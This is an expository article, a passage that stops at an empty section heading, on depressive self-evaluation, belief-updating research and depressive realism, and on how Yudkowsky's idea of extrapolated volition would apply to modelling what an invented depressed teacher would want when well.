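# Depressive Self-Evaluation, Depressive Realism, and Whether to Model a Depressed Person as They Would Be When Well

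## Depression, self-evaluation and extrapolating what a person would want

Depression is a mental illness in which a person has low mood, or loses interest and pleasure in most things, for weeks or months at a time. Malhi, Bell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Depression*, a review in *The Lancet*, that about a quarter of a billion people have it. About one adult in 15 has it in any given year, and one in five at some point in life.

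Depressed people tend to judge themselves and their prospects harshly. This is a problem for anyone trying to work out what a depressed person would want on reflection, such as a friend, a doctor or the designer of an AI system. A helper should presumably correct for harsh judgements that are mistaken. But some of them may be accurate. According to the depressive realism hypothesis of 1979, depressed people judge some matters more accurately than other people do. Some harsh judgements may also express what the person now cares about. A helper who "corrects" either kind is replacing the person's view with someone else's.

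### What a depressive episode is

Depression comes in episodes. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Depression*, symptoms in an episode are present most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Doctors diagnose depression using two manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Both require at least five symptoms, at least one of which must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other symptoms are changes in sleep, changes in appetite or weight, restlessness or slowing, fatigue, poor concentration, feelings of worthlessness or of excessive or inappropriate guilt, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. ICD-11 adds hopelessness, so *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* gives the ICD-11 rule as five of ten symptoms, while DSM-5-TR lists nine.

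Worthlessness, guilt and hopelessness differ from most of these symptoms, such as sleeping too little, because they involve judgements that could be wrong, about one's own value, past conduct and future. Clinicians have to assess the judgement behind guilt, since they cannot call guilt "excessive" without some view of what the person did. The criterion for worthlessness has no such qualifier. A person can also meet the five-symptom rule with none of these three, so a diagnosis alone does not establish that someone's self-evaluation (their judgement of their own abilities, worth and prospects) has turned harsh.

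### Questionnaires and interviews

Clinicians grade a depressive episode by the number and intensity of its symptoms and how much they impair functioning. Researchers more often use a questionnaire, most commonly the PHQ-9, which has one question for each of the nine American diagnostic criteria. People rate how often each symptom has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. In *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA*, scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. Some of the correlation between questionnaire scores and harsh self-evaluation arises because one of the nine questions covers worthlessness and guilt.

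*Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* lists things that a diagnostic interview covers and a questionnaire leaves out: the person's history, other medical conditions that can cause the same symptoms, and the effect on daily life. In semi-structured interviews, the research standard, a trained clinician can also follow up on answers and use judgement.

The gap between the two methods is large. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, cite a pooled analysis of 44,503 people in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 identified 85% of those with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those without it. If 50 people in a population of 1,000 are depressed, a test with that accuracy finds about 43 of them and also flags about 143 of the 950 who are not depressed. In a national survey of 8,301 American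 adults, Köse and colleagues found that 788, or 9.5%, scored 10 or more. That is fewer than the pooled figures imply, so they concluded that false alarms are rarer in the general population than in the diagnostic studies. Even so, their most precise estimate of the true rate, made with a cutoff of 12, was 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.3% to 8.2%.

The two methods also pick out different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compared the PHQ-9 with a structured interview in 4,483 German adults. Only 54.5% of the people who met the questionnaire's criteria also met the interview's, and only 37.9% of those who met the interview's criteria also met the questionnaire's. Psychologists call people who score high on a questionnaire but have no clinical diagnosis "dysphoric", and a finding about dysphoric volunteers may not hold for people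 in a depressive episode.

### How episodes end and return

Most depressive episodes end, and Malhi and colleagues report that in community settings most remit after two to six months and resolve within a year. Among patients of general practitioners and specialists, between a third and a half are still unwell after a year. Remission means that the symptoms have largely gone, usually for at least two months according to *Analysis of depressive episodes, their recurrence and pharmacologic treatment*. If symptoms return soon after that, doctors call it a relapse within the same episode. A new episode after full recovery is a recurrence.

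How often depression returns depends heavily on which patients a study follows. Malhi and colleagues say that nearly a quarter of people have a further episode within five years of the first onset. Riiser, Smith-Sivertsen and colleagues (2025), in *Depression care trajectories and associations with subsequent depressive episode*, cite a figure of almost half, which includes relapses as well as recurrences. Their own study covered 9,027 Norwegian patients who had already had more than one episode. After a full year without seeing a doctor about depression, 27.8% of these patients had a new episode within the next twelve months.

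Recurrence also varies with the type of depression. In *Is melancholia a distinct syndrome?*, a 50-year follow-up of a Swedish community, two thirds of people with ordinary depression never had a second episode. Only about a quarter of those with melancholia, a severe form, avoided one, though that group had just 46 people. Hospital patients do worse than the first years of either Swedish group would suggest. *Stability of remission rates in a 3-year follow-up* reports that 52% of treated inpatients moved in or out of remission over three years and only 36% stayed in remission throughout, though many patients dropped out.

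For most people with depression, the "well self" (the person as they are outside an episode) is who they were recently and will probably be again. For a minority, that state comes and goes, and a helper would have trouble saying which months count as normal.

### Extrapolated volition

AI theory has a precise version of the idea of modelling what someone would want under stated improvements. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal people should give to a machine far more capable than themselves. He proposed that it should work out what humankind would want if people were better informed and closer to their own ideals, and act where those improved wishes agree. The paper never mentions depression, but it starts from the case of a single person, which is the version a helper needs.

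That person is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, and Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why a helper who hands over box A has not helped. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and will wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond and named A only because of his guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

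Yudkowsky then expands this into four clauses. Two of them are that a person's extrapolated volition is what they would wish for if they "knew more", which covers Fred and the boxes, and if they "thought faster". He illustrates the second with someone who has an elaborate plan of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana, but would find and prefer a much simpler plan after another week's thought.

The next clause is "were more the people we wished we were". Fred now wants to kill a man called Steve because he hates him, though he rationalises this by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred were reduced, as he would wish, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This conclusion depends on Fred's self-ideal, the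 kind of person he wishes he were.

The last of the four clauses, "had grown up farther together", rules out modelling the person as if they did all their growing alone. People change through talking and spending time with others, so the extrapolation should include these. Beyond the four clauses, the extrapolation should count only those desires that the person would want it to count.

Yudkowsky also offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance, they could not understand the wish at all. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, with high spread meaning that it gives several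 different answers, each fairly likely. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone will not want a banana if they get one but will complain if they don't. As distance and spread grow, the extrapolation's weight as a reason to do something should fall much faster than its weight as a reason not to.

Yudkowsky's rule is stricter for one person helping another. The helper should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He notes that society accepts some exceptions, such as between parents and children.

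Researchers still describe the proposal in terms that fit depression well. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) present it as a remedy for current wishes that may be "confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent, and self-destructive". They do not themselves assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

### Mara

Mara is an invented person, a schoolteacher some weeks into a depressive episode. She says four things:

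- "My pupils learn less than my colleagues' pupils."
- "Nothing good will happen to me next month."
- "I am worthless."
- "I wish I were someone who asked nothing of anybody."

Anyone with access to the school's records can check the claim about her pupils now, and may find that she is right. They would need to account for where each class started, since a class that began the year behind may have learned more than one that finished ahead of it.

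Mara's claim about next month is a forecast, so she can write it down today and compare it with what happens, provided she says beforehand what would count as good. Defining "good" matters more for her than for most people because loss of pleasure is a symptom of depression. If a friend visits and Mara feels nothing, whether something good happened depends on whether "good" refers to the visit or to how she felt about it. Her forecast can also help make itself true if it leads her to turn the visit down.

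"I am worthless" is an evaluation. Mara may give reasons for it, such as her pupils' results, and someone can check those reasons, but no school record can settle whether she is worthless.

The wish to ask nothing of anybody is an ideal of how to be, and it is neither true nor false. Many people who have never been depressed admire self-sufficiency and want more of it.

Depression makes this last statement the hardest part of the theory to apply, because the clause about the people we wished we were takes the self-ideal as an input. Mara wishes she were someone who makes no demands. An extrapolated Mara who was closer to that ideal would turn down a colleague's offer of help, and she might cancel her doctor's appointment because it takes up somebody's time. Fred's ideal corrected the hatred, but Mara's ideal may itself be a product of the depressive episode. If so, the clause cannot correct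 it and would carry the depression into the model of what she wants on reflection.

The claim that the episode produced Mara's ideal is inferred from the symptoms of depression, and nobody has measured it in her. A person who feels worthless and guilty has an obvious motive for wanting to burden others less, but Mara may have held the same ideal for twenty years. *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance*, a philosophical paper on melancholic depression, adds a complication. Philosophers usually explain a loss of self-government either by urges that a person cannot resist or by an inability to reflect on oneself at all. The paper argues that a depressed person can also lose it by never forming the desire that she most wants to act on. If so, Mara's current wishes may be incomplete as well as distorted, and a model built from the wishes she reports would not show what is missing.

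Yudkowsky's account of extrapolation gives a reason not to start by asking what the well Mara would want. He writes that an extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", because a person's idea of what counts as wiser must come from somewhere. A quality such as wisdom can't be defined as whatever someone with more of it would say it is. One can instead ask what Mara would think if she knew more, put the next question to that improved Mara, and keep track of the growing distance from the current one. The closest he comes to her situation is a discussion of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. He raises the possibility that their own extrapolated wishes might not include being rescued, but leaves the question open. Mara, unlike all of them, was well fairly recently.

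His measures give odd results when the starting point is a depressed person. Suppose the records show that Mara's pupils do as well as anyone's. Last year she would have readily accepted this, but now she may say that the tests were easy. Distance depends on what the current self would readily agree to, and the episode affects that readiness, so the same small correction can be a short step for her in one month and a medium one in another. If she wants to ask nothing of anybody but also wants very much to stop feeling like this, which would mean asking for help, her volition is muddled. If the result of the extrapolation depends on which of these wishes it follows first, there is spread as well.

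### Three candidate models

Suppose the colleague offers to take two of Mara's classes for the rest of the term, and a helper has to predict what Mara would want on reflection.

One model represents her as she is, keeping all four statements. Since she thinks little of herself and wants to ask for nothing, it probably predicts that she would refuse.

Another approach models Mara with her factual beliefs corrected. It replaces her belief about her pupils with one that matches the records, and her forecast for next month with the best available estimate. It keeps her judgment that she is worthless and her self-ideal unless she would revise them herself on learning the facts. Its prediction about the offer depends on how much that judgment and her self-ideal were based on the corrected beliefs.

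The remaining model represents Mara as she would be when well, including what she would want outside the episode. Any of the four statements may change, including the ideal. Evidence for this model would come from what she wanted before she fell ill, what she said after any earlier episode, and what the people who know her remember. A helper could use all of this if Mara has been well for most of her adult life. With someone like the inpatients who kept moving in and out of remission, the helper would first have to decide which period of the person's life to look at.

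## How depression lowers a person's view of themselves

Mara could have come to believe she is worthless in several ways. She may have started with a low opinion of herself that the evidence has not yet changed, or she may discount good news. She may also judge herself by a higher standard than she did last year. Correcting her view would require something different in each case.

### Beck's theory

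The American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed the best-known theory of depressed thinking in the 1960s and 1970s. In his theory, childhood experiences such as losing a parent or facing constant criticism leave some people with negative *schemas*, which are lasting assumptions they use to interpret events. Mara's schema might be "people only value me when I am useful". A schema can stay inactive for years until something happens that resembles the experiences that formed it. If Mara's class does badly in an exam, the schema becomes active, and she begins to interpret other events by it, including ones unrelated to exams.

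An active schema produces *automatic thoughts*, which are quick and unprompted and feel like plain observations, so the person rarely checks them. Beck sorted them into negative views of oneself, one's world and one's future, which psychologists call the cognitive triad. Mara's "I am worthless" is a view of herself, and "Nothing good will happen to me next month" is a view of her future. Thinking that her colleagues merely put up with her would be a view of her world. Beck held that such thoughts cause much of the rest of the episode. Someone who expects every visit to go badly will feel low and stay at home, and so will have fewer good experiences to counter that expectation.

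In *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* (1979), Beck and three colleagues described six typical errors of inference that protect these thoughts from correction:

- *Arbitrary inference* means drawing a conclusion without evidence for it. A colleague passes Mara without a greeting, and she concludes that he despises her.
- *Selective abstraction* means judging a whole situation by one detail. An inspector praises most of her lesson and criticises one part, and she remembers a bad inspection.
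- *Overgeneralisation* means drawing a broad rule from one or two cases. One pupil fails, and Mara decides that she can't teach anybody.
- *Magnification and minimisation* mean getting the size of things wrong. She treats a late register as a disaster and a good set of results as nothing.
- *Personalisation* means taking responsibility for events without a reason to. A pupil changes schools because his family moves, and she thinks she drove him away.
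- *Dichotomous thinking* means using only extreme categories. Mara is not an excellent teacher, so she must be a useless one.

Mara's schema is a belief she holds before she sees new evidence, while the six errors are faults in how she handles evidence. Beck's theory includes both a low starting belief and biased learning, but does not specify how much each contributes. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, Gagne, Agai and colleagues (2022) treat the schema as a source of "priors", the statistical term for beliefs a person holds before seeing the evidence. They ask separately whether the person learns more from bad news than from good.

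Cognitive therapy, which Beck based on the theory, addresses both. A patient writes down an automatic thought, lists the evidence for and against it, and tests it, for example by accepting an invitation and noting how the evening went. Many patients improve, but this does not prove that their thoughts were false, because the treatment also gets people out of the house, which might lift their mood whatever they believed.

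### Hopelessness theory

Lyn Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy published hopelessness theory in 1989 to explain one kind of depression, which they named hopelessness depression. Some people habitually blame bad events on causes that are stable (lasting) and global (affecting many parts of life). Some also tend to infer that further bad things will follow, or that the event reveals a flaw in them. When something bad happens to such people, they are likely to become hopeless, meaning that they expect to miss what they most want or suffer what they most dread, and believe that nothing they do can change it. Abramson, Metalsky and Alloy held that this hopelessness is enough to bring on depression.

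Suppose again that Mara's class does badly in its exam. She might put this down to the school cutting her lessons that term, a temporary cause that affects only that class. If she decides instead that she is bad at explaining things, she has reason to expect failure next year and with every other class. The theory also predicts that her self-esteem will fall, because this cause lies in her. If she blamed a lasting cause outside herself, such as permanent cuts to the school's budget, she could become hopeless about her work without thinking less of herself.

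Mara's inferences in this chain don't have to be wrong, since she may really be bad at explaining things. Beck described depressed thinking as full of errors. But Abramson and Alloy, who had proposed depressive realism ten years before they published hopelessness theory, did not make error part of that theory. On their account, a helper has to check whether a hopeless person's explanation is true rather than assume it is mistaken.

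### Lower ratings or higher standards

People can also feel inadequate because of the standards they compare themselves with. In his 1987 self-discrepancy theory, the American psychologist Tory Higgins distinguished the *actual self* (the qualities someone thinks they have) from the *ideal self* (the qualities they would like to have) and the *ought self* (the qualities they think they have a duty to have). Higgins proposed that falling short of the ideal self leads to sadness, disappointment and dissatisfaction, while falling short of the ought self leads to fear and restlessness. He measured the gaps by asking people to list words describing each self and counting the matches and mismatches between the lists.

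The size of the gap between a person's self-rating and their ideal doesn't show which of the two changed. If Mara rates herself 4 out of 10 as a teacher and her ideal is 8, her rating may have dropped from 6, or her ideal may have risen from 6. The theory predicts the same sadness either way. A helper can use facts about her teaching to correct a rating that has dropped from an accurate 6, but those facts won't narrow the gap if the 4 was accurate all along and her ideal has risen.

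Marwood, Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *The Fake IQ Test*, tested how people rate their own performance. Participants saw pairs of geometric shapes and had 5.5 seconds to judge, for example, which was larger. The instructions described this as a test of analytical ability, but the two shapes were always equal on the property being judged, so nobody could do better than anyone else. After every ten pairs, participants estimated how many they had got right, judged whether they had done better or worse than average, and rated how satisfied they were.

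The first experiment compared 30 people in a depressive episode, whom the researchers had diagnosed by interview, with 20 people without a psychiatric history. The depressed group thought they had made more mistakes (d = 0.81, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.81 standard deviations apart). They also rated themselves lower against other people (d = 0.90) and were less satisfied (d = 0.61). The researchers gave no feedback on performance, so the differences presumably came from what people already believed about themselves.

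These results are also weak evidence against the idea that depressed people hold higher standards. Satisfaction depends on both how a person rates their performance and the standard they hold it to. If depressed people had also held much higher standards, we would expect the groups to differ most in satisfaction, but they differed least there. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked how much doing well mattered to them. The evidence is weak because there were only 50 participants and their answers to the three questions were strongly correlated.

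It is also uncertain what the Fake IQ Test measures. People's scores did not correlate with the severity of their depression, or with questionnaires on self-criticism, rumination and worry. Marwood and colleagues suggest that the test may measure something closer to perfectionism, in which case people's standards would again be part of the explanation. The test also cannot show whose judgement was better. Everyone was in fact average, so depressed people who said "worse than average" and healthy people who said "better than average" were both wrong.

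The evidence that depressed people rate themselves lower is therefore better than the evidence that they raise their standards. But Mara's wish to ask nothing of anybody is a standard, and a test about shapes would not detect a change in it.

### Starting beliefs and learning

A low starting belief and biased learning have different effects, as a small calculation shows. Suppose three new teachers each want to know how often their lessons go well. After each lesson, an observer tells the teacher whether it went well. Six of each teacher's first ten lessons go well.

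The calculation represents a teacher's belief as a Beta distribution, the standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(5,5) is the belief of someone who has, in effect, seen five successes and five failures, and its average is 5/(5+5) = 0.5. Each new success adds one to the first number, and each new failure adds one to the second.

Ruth starts at Beta(5,5) and counts every lesson in full. After ten lessons she is at Beta(11,9), an average of 0.55. Tom starts at Beta(2,8), so he expects only a fifth of his lessons to go well. He also counts every lesson in full and ends at Beta(8,12), an average of 0.40. Ines starts where Ruth did but counts each success at half weight. Her six good lessons add only 3, so she ends at Beta(8,9), an average of about 0.47.

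| | Start | After 10 lessons | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: even start, full weight | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Tom: low start, full weight | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Ines: even start, successes at half weight | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

If six lessons in ten keep going well, Tom looks worse off than Ines after ten lessons but overtakes her before the twentieth. He learns correctly from the evidence and ends up at the right answer, 0.6. Ines's opinion of herself falls even though most of her lessons go well. It gets further from the truth as the evidence builds up, and it will settle at about 0.43 however many lessons she teaches.

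The more firmly someone holds a belief, the less new evidence changes it. If Tom had started at Beta(20,80), his average would still be 0.20, but ten lessons would move him only to 0.24. To an observer he would seem to be refusing good news, though he would be weighing it correctly against many remembered failures. To tell him from Ines, the observer would also have to see how he responds to bad news, because Tom gives good and bad lessons the same weight and Ines doesn't.

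### Learning about life events

Korn, Sharot and colleagues (2014), in *Depression is related to an absence of optimistically biased belief updating*, compared 18 patients with major depression and 19 healthy people. Participants estimated their own chance of experiencing each of 70 adverse life events. After each estimate they saw the average chance for someone living in similar circumstances, and later they estimated all 70 again. For someone who guessed 40%, an average of 25% is good news and an average of 55% is bad news.

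Healthy participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. The patients as a group did not, and the more severe a patient's depression, the more they learned from bad news relative to good. Patients also gave higher initial estimates of their risk, so the study found signs of both mechanisms. It was small, and 13 of the 18 patients were taking medication. *Losing the rose tinted glasses* (Garrett, Sharot and colleagues, 2014), by an overlapping group of researchers, used the same kind of task with brain imaging. It describes the patients' learning as unbiased and the healthy participants' as skewed towards good news.

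The first independent replication came eight years later. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, recruited 54 people who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9 and 56 who scored 4 or less. They tested everyone online and did not conduct diagnostic interviews, though 46 of the 54 high scorers said they currently had depression. The researchers used 40 negative events and added 40 positive ones. For the negative events they confirmed the earlier finding:

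| Negative events | Healthy group | Depressed group |
|---|---|---|
| Average first estimate of own risk | 36% | 45% |
| Change after good news | 12.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Change after bad news | 8.0 points | 11.3 points |
| Share of the gap closed after good news | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Share of the gap closed after bad news | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The "gap" is the distance between a person's first estimate and the average they then saw. In Hobbs and colleagues' figures, the two groups differed more after bad news, which moved the depressed group 3.3 points further than the healthy group. After good news the difference was 2 points, which could easily be chance. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as a failure to take in good news.

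The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much each mechanism mattered. The depressed group started with higher estimates of their risk, so the average risks were good news for them more often, on about 26 events against 22 for the healthy group. Multiplying the number of events by the size of the changes shows that both groups lowered their estimates by about 4 points overall, so the initial difference of about 9 points remained. If the depressed group had closed the same share of each gap between their estimate and the average as the healthy group did, their estimates would have fallen by about 8 points. Biased learning therefore preserved much of the difference, but one round of healthy learning would still have left about half of it.

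Critics of this task object that a person's own risk can differ from the average. Gagne and colleagues note that someone with a family history of cancer has good reason to estimate their risk as above average, and to keep that estimate after seeing the average. In both groups that Hobbs and colleagues tested, about 58% of participants also disagreed that the averages were accurate, although the effects grew stronger when the researchers excluded these people.

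The positive events were a check on whether the task measures optimism at all. A truly optimistic learner should respond more to good news whether the event is a divorce or a promotion. But healthy participants moved their estimates for positive events by 7.8 points after good news and by the same amount after bad. When the researchers instead measured the share of the gap closed, both groups responded more to good news about positive events, and to a similar extent. Hobbs and colleagues call these results inconclusive and accept that they might count as evidence against the task. Garrett and Sharot (2017) had already defended it in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They reported that optimistic learning appears for both kinds of event and argued that the critics' methods were flawed. The dispute is still open, so the replication shows that the pattern for negative events recurs without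 fully establishing its cause.

### Separating the two mechanisms

Gagne and colleagues designed a task to avoid the problem with averages by giving people feedback about themselves. About 65 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote profiles for an imaginary technology internship, with their grades, test scores and a short description of themselves as a teammate. They then chose whom they would rather work with from pairs of other students' profiles. Next, each student estimated the probability that they were in the more popular half, and revised the estimate after seeing each of 20 real choices between their own profile and another student's. Everyone received ten acceptances and ten rejections.

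The researchers fitted a model to each student's answers. In the version that fitted best, a belief μ changes after each piece of feedback as follows:

μ(new) = μ(old) + η × (b × X − μ(old))

X is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and the model caps the belief at 1. The learning rate η sets how far the belief moves after each result. The bias b is 1 for a student who weighs acceptances and rejections equally, above 1 for one who gives acceptances extra weight, and below 1 for one who discounts them, as Ines does. The model also estimates the belief the student held before any feedback, so it can distinguish someone like Tom from someone like Ines.

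Depression and anxiety often occur together, so Gagne and colleagues used questionnaires to separate symptoms particular to depression, such as loss of pleasure, from those particular to anxiety and those common to both. Students with more depression-specific symptoms had lower starting beliefs (a correlation of −0.33, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Depression was not reliably related to learning bias (−0.13). Anxious students did not have lower starting beliefs (−0.07), but they learned more from rejections than from acceptances (−0.32).

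The link between depression and lower starting beliefs barely changed after accounting for how often other students had actually chosen each profile, so those beliefs did not simply reflect lower popularity. Students in general had little idea how popular they were, and depression made them neither better nor worse at judging it.

These findings come from students, few of whom were likely to be severely ill. Another limitation is that the analysis set apart the symptoms that depression shares with anxiety, and most depressed patients have many of these. The low beliefs also may not have been specifically about the self. Students with more depression-specific symptoms tended to think another student's chances were lower too, though this relationship was weaker and could be due to chance.

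The belief a participant brings to an experiment may come from years of biased learning. Gagne and colleagues mention schemas from childhood as one possible source. Another is selective memory, since depressed people recall negative experiences more readily. Someone who weighs evidence fairly but mainly remembers her failures would look like Tom in the laboratory, even though a bias keeps her starting belief low.

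*Belief Updating Deficits in Depression*, a preprint meta-analysis of 33 papers covering 3,431 people, found that people with more depressive symptoms revise their beliefs slightly less after positive information. The correlation was −0.11, so symptoms account for about 1% of the variation in how much people revise. There was no relationship for negative information. The studies' results were largely consistent, and there was no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

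The pooled result differs from what Hobbs and colleagues found, since their groups differed most after bad news. The type of task may matter, as the deficit for good news varied with the task in the meta-analysis. Severity may matter too. Hobbs and colleagues found little sign that learning changed steadily as symptoms rose, and suggested that the effect may appear only in more severe depression. If so, a correlation across mostly mild cases would understate it. On present evidence, low starting beliefs distinguish depressed people from others more strongly and consistently than biased learning does, though biased learning may matter a great deal for some.

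### How people discount good news

Researchers led by the psychologist Tobias Kube have studied how depressed people respond to good news that contradicts their low expectations. They call discounting such news *cognitive immunisation*. Kube, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *How negative mood hinders belief updating in depression*, measured three forms of it with a questionnaire. A person can decide that a test has nothing to do with the parts of life that matter, that the feedback is not credible, or that the result was an exception. If Mara learned that her pupils had done well, she might think "exams don't measure teaching", "the head is just being kind" or "it was an easy year".

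In a typical experiment from this group, the researchers tell participants that they are about to take a very difficult test, which lowers their expectations. Participants then read short descriptions of situations and judge how strongly the person in each felt various emotions. The researchers chose this test because people find it hard to tell how well they are doing on it. After each part, the researchers tell everyone that they are among the best 15% of participants. Before and after the test, participants rate how well they expect to do on it and on unfamiliar tasks in general.

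Kube, Rief and colleagues (2018), in *Why dysfunctional expectations in depression persist*, compared people with major depression to healthy people and concluded that depressed people have more difficulty changing their expectations after experiences that contradict them. Depressed participants kept their low expectations when the researchers encouraged them to discount contradictory feedback, and discouraging this discounting helped them revise. Kube and colleagues think that such discounting, which they call cognitive immunisation, may be a core reason why these expectations persist.

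Later work has made this less certain. *Intraindividual Trajectories of Belief Updating in Relation to Depressive Symptoms* followed 391 people without a clinical diagnosis, about half of them with elevated symptoms, over a series of trials. Those with more symptoms again took in less of the positive feedback. But *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs* reports three experiments, also with people outside clinical care, in which immunisation did not explain how people revised their beliefs about themselves. A summary of Kube's project from the DFG, the German research funder, accepts that immunisation may be relevant but calls for a "differentiated" view of its importance. Depressed people may well learn less from good news without using the three excuses covered by the questionnaire.

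It is also hard to call this discounting an error, because the researchers told every participant that they were in the top 15%, which was false for most of them. Participants who doubted the feedback were usually right to, and the healthy participants who raised their expectations were simply more trusting. The experiments do show that the same message from the same source raises depressed people's expectations less than healthy people's.

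A person's mood at the time may also affect how far they revise their expectations. Kube, Kirchner and colleagues showed 101 people with at least mild symptoms a sad film clip, a funny one, or no clip before they took the test. The clips had no significant effect on revision, though people with more severe symptoms revised less. A second experiment compared sad and happy moods in 81 hospital patients with major depression, and those in the sad condition revised their expectations less. Because there was no neutral group, it's unclear whether sadness hindered revision or happiness helped it.

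### What this means for correcting someone's view

If Mara is like Tom, the helper's job is mostly to supply facts. She expects too little, but she will weigh what she hears, so the school's records should raise her estimate of her teaching. The helper may need patience, because a firm belief takes a lot of evidence to shift. She isn't necessarily unreasonable if one good set of results leaves her unconvinced.

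If she is like Ines, more facts may not change her view of herself, or may lower it. Mixed evidence that would encourage most people will discourage her if she gives the good part only half its weight. A helper would do better to ask her, before the results arrive, what she would accept as a sign of good teaching, so that she can't easily decide afterwards that the exam was too easy. It may also help to choose a day when her mood is better, though the evidence for that comes from one experiment with patients.

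The difference also affects the model of Mara with her factual beliefs corrected. Yudkowsky's phrase "knew more" has two possible readings here. One could give an imagined Mara all the evidence and let her draw her own conclusions, or set her belief directly to what the evidence supports. For someone like Tom, the two give nearly the same result once there is enough evidence. Ines would still underrate herself after seeing every record the school holds, so letting her draw her own conclusions keeps the distortion in the model. Setting her belief directly removes it, but the model then includes a conclusion that she would not reach herself.

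Whether that is acceptable may depend on what Mara thinks of how she judges. Most people want to weigh evidence fairly, and if she does too, correcting for her habit of discounting good news applies her own standard. It would resemble Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred, who did not want to act from hatred. Mara might reply that she is already being fair and that other people are too easily pleased. A helper would then need to show that she treats good and bad news differently, for example by asking whether she would also dismiss bad results because the exam was unusually hard.

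## The button-and-light experiments behind depressive realism

We can't tell whether Mara's low opinion of herself is accurate without knowing what the right opinion would be, and for most self-evaluations nobody knows that. The American psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson avoided this problem by asking people about a green light that the experimenters controlled. The hypothesis of depressive realism comes from their 1979 paper, *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*.

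### Four experiments with a green light

Alloy and Abramson wanted to test the theory of learned helplessness, which explains depression by a belief that one's actions make no difference to what happens. The theory predicts that depressed people will underestimate their control over events, or at least estimate it lower than other people do. Alloy and Abramson also inferred from it that people who are not depressed will overestimate their control.

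They recruited 288 undergraduates and divided them equally into depressed and nondepressed groups using the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire with a maximum score of 63. *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs* (Bujold, Henry and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of this research, gives the cutoff as 10 points. That is a mild score, and nobody interviewed the students to diagnose them, so they were dysphoric rather than clinically depressed.

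Each student completed a series of trials, typically 40, with an experimenter in the room. On each trial the student had three seconds to press a button or leave it alone, and then the light either came on or stayed off. About 14 seconds passed between trials. At the end, the student rated how much control they had had over the light, from 0% to 100%. Students also estimated how often the light had come on when they pressed the button and when they didn't.

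To score the ratings, the experimenters needed a definition of control. They used the contingency between pressing and the light, written ΔP, which is the chance of the light after a press minus its chance without one. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* (2018) gives the formula:

ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of presses that the light did and did not follow, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for trials without a press. If the light comes on after 75% of presses and 25% of non-presses, ΔP is 0.5, or 50% control. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, ΔP is 0, even though the student often sees it light up.

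In the first experiment, the students had 25%, 50% or 75% control over the light, and nothing was at stake. Both depressed and nondepressed students judged their control well. This was already a problem for helplessness theory, which predicted that the depressed students would underestimate their control.

The second experiment gave the students no control at all. The light came on in a quarter of the trials for some of them and in three quarters for others, whatever they did. Depressed students were accurate in both conditions. Nondepressed students were accurate when the light was rare, but believed they had a fair amount of control over it when it was frequent.

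In the third experiment the students again had no control, but this time money was at stake. Everyone started with a small sum, and each time the light came on, some students gained money and others lost it. Nondepressed students overestimated their control when the light meant a gain.

In the fourth experiment, money was at stake and the students had 50% control over the light. This time the nondepressed students made the opposite mistake, underestimating their control when the light cost them money. The depressed students' ratings were again accurate.

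So only the nondepressed students made errors, and the errors were of a kind that protects self-esteem. These students took credit for welcome events they had not caused and too little responsibility for losses they could have reduced. But the groups were small. According to Bujold and colleagues' tables, most comparisons in the first three experiments were between eight depressed and eight nondepressed students, and those in the fourth compared four with four. A few unusual students could change such results substantially.

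### What the later studies add up to

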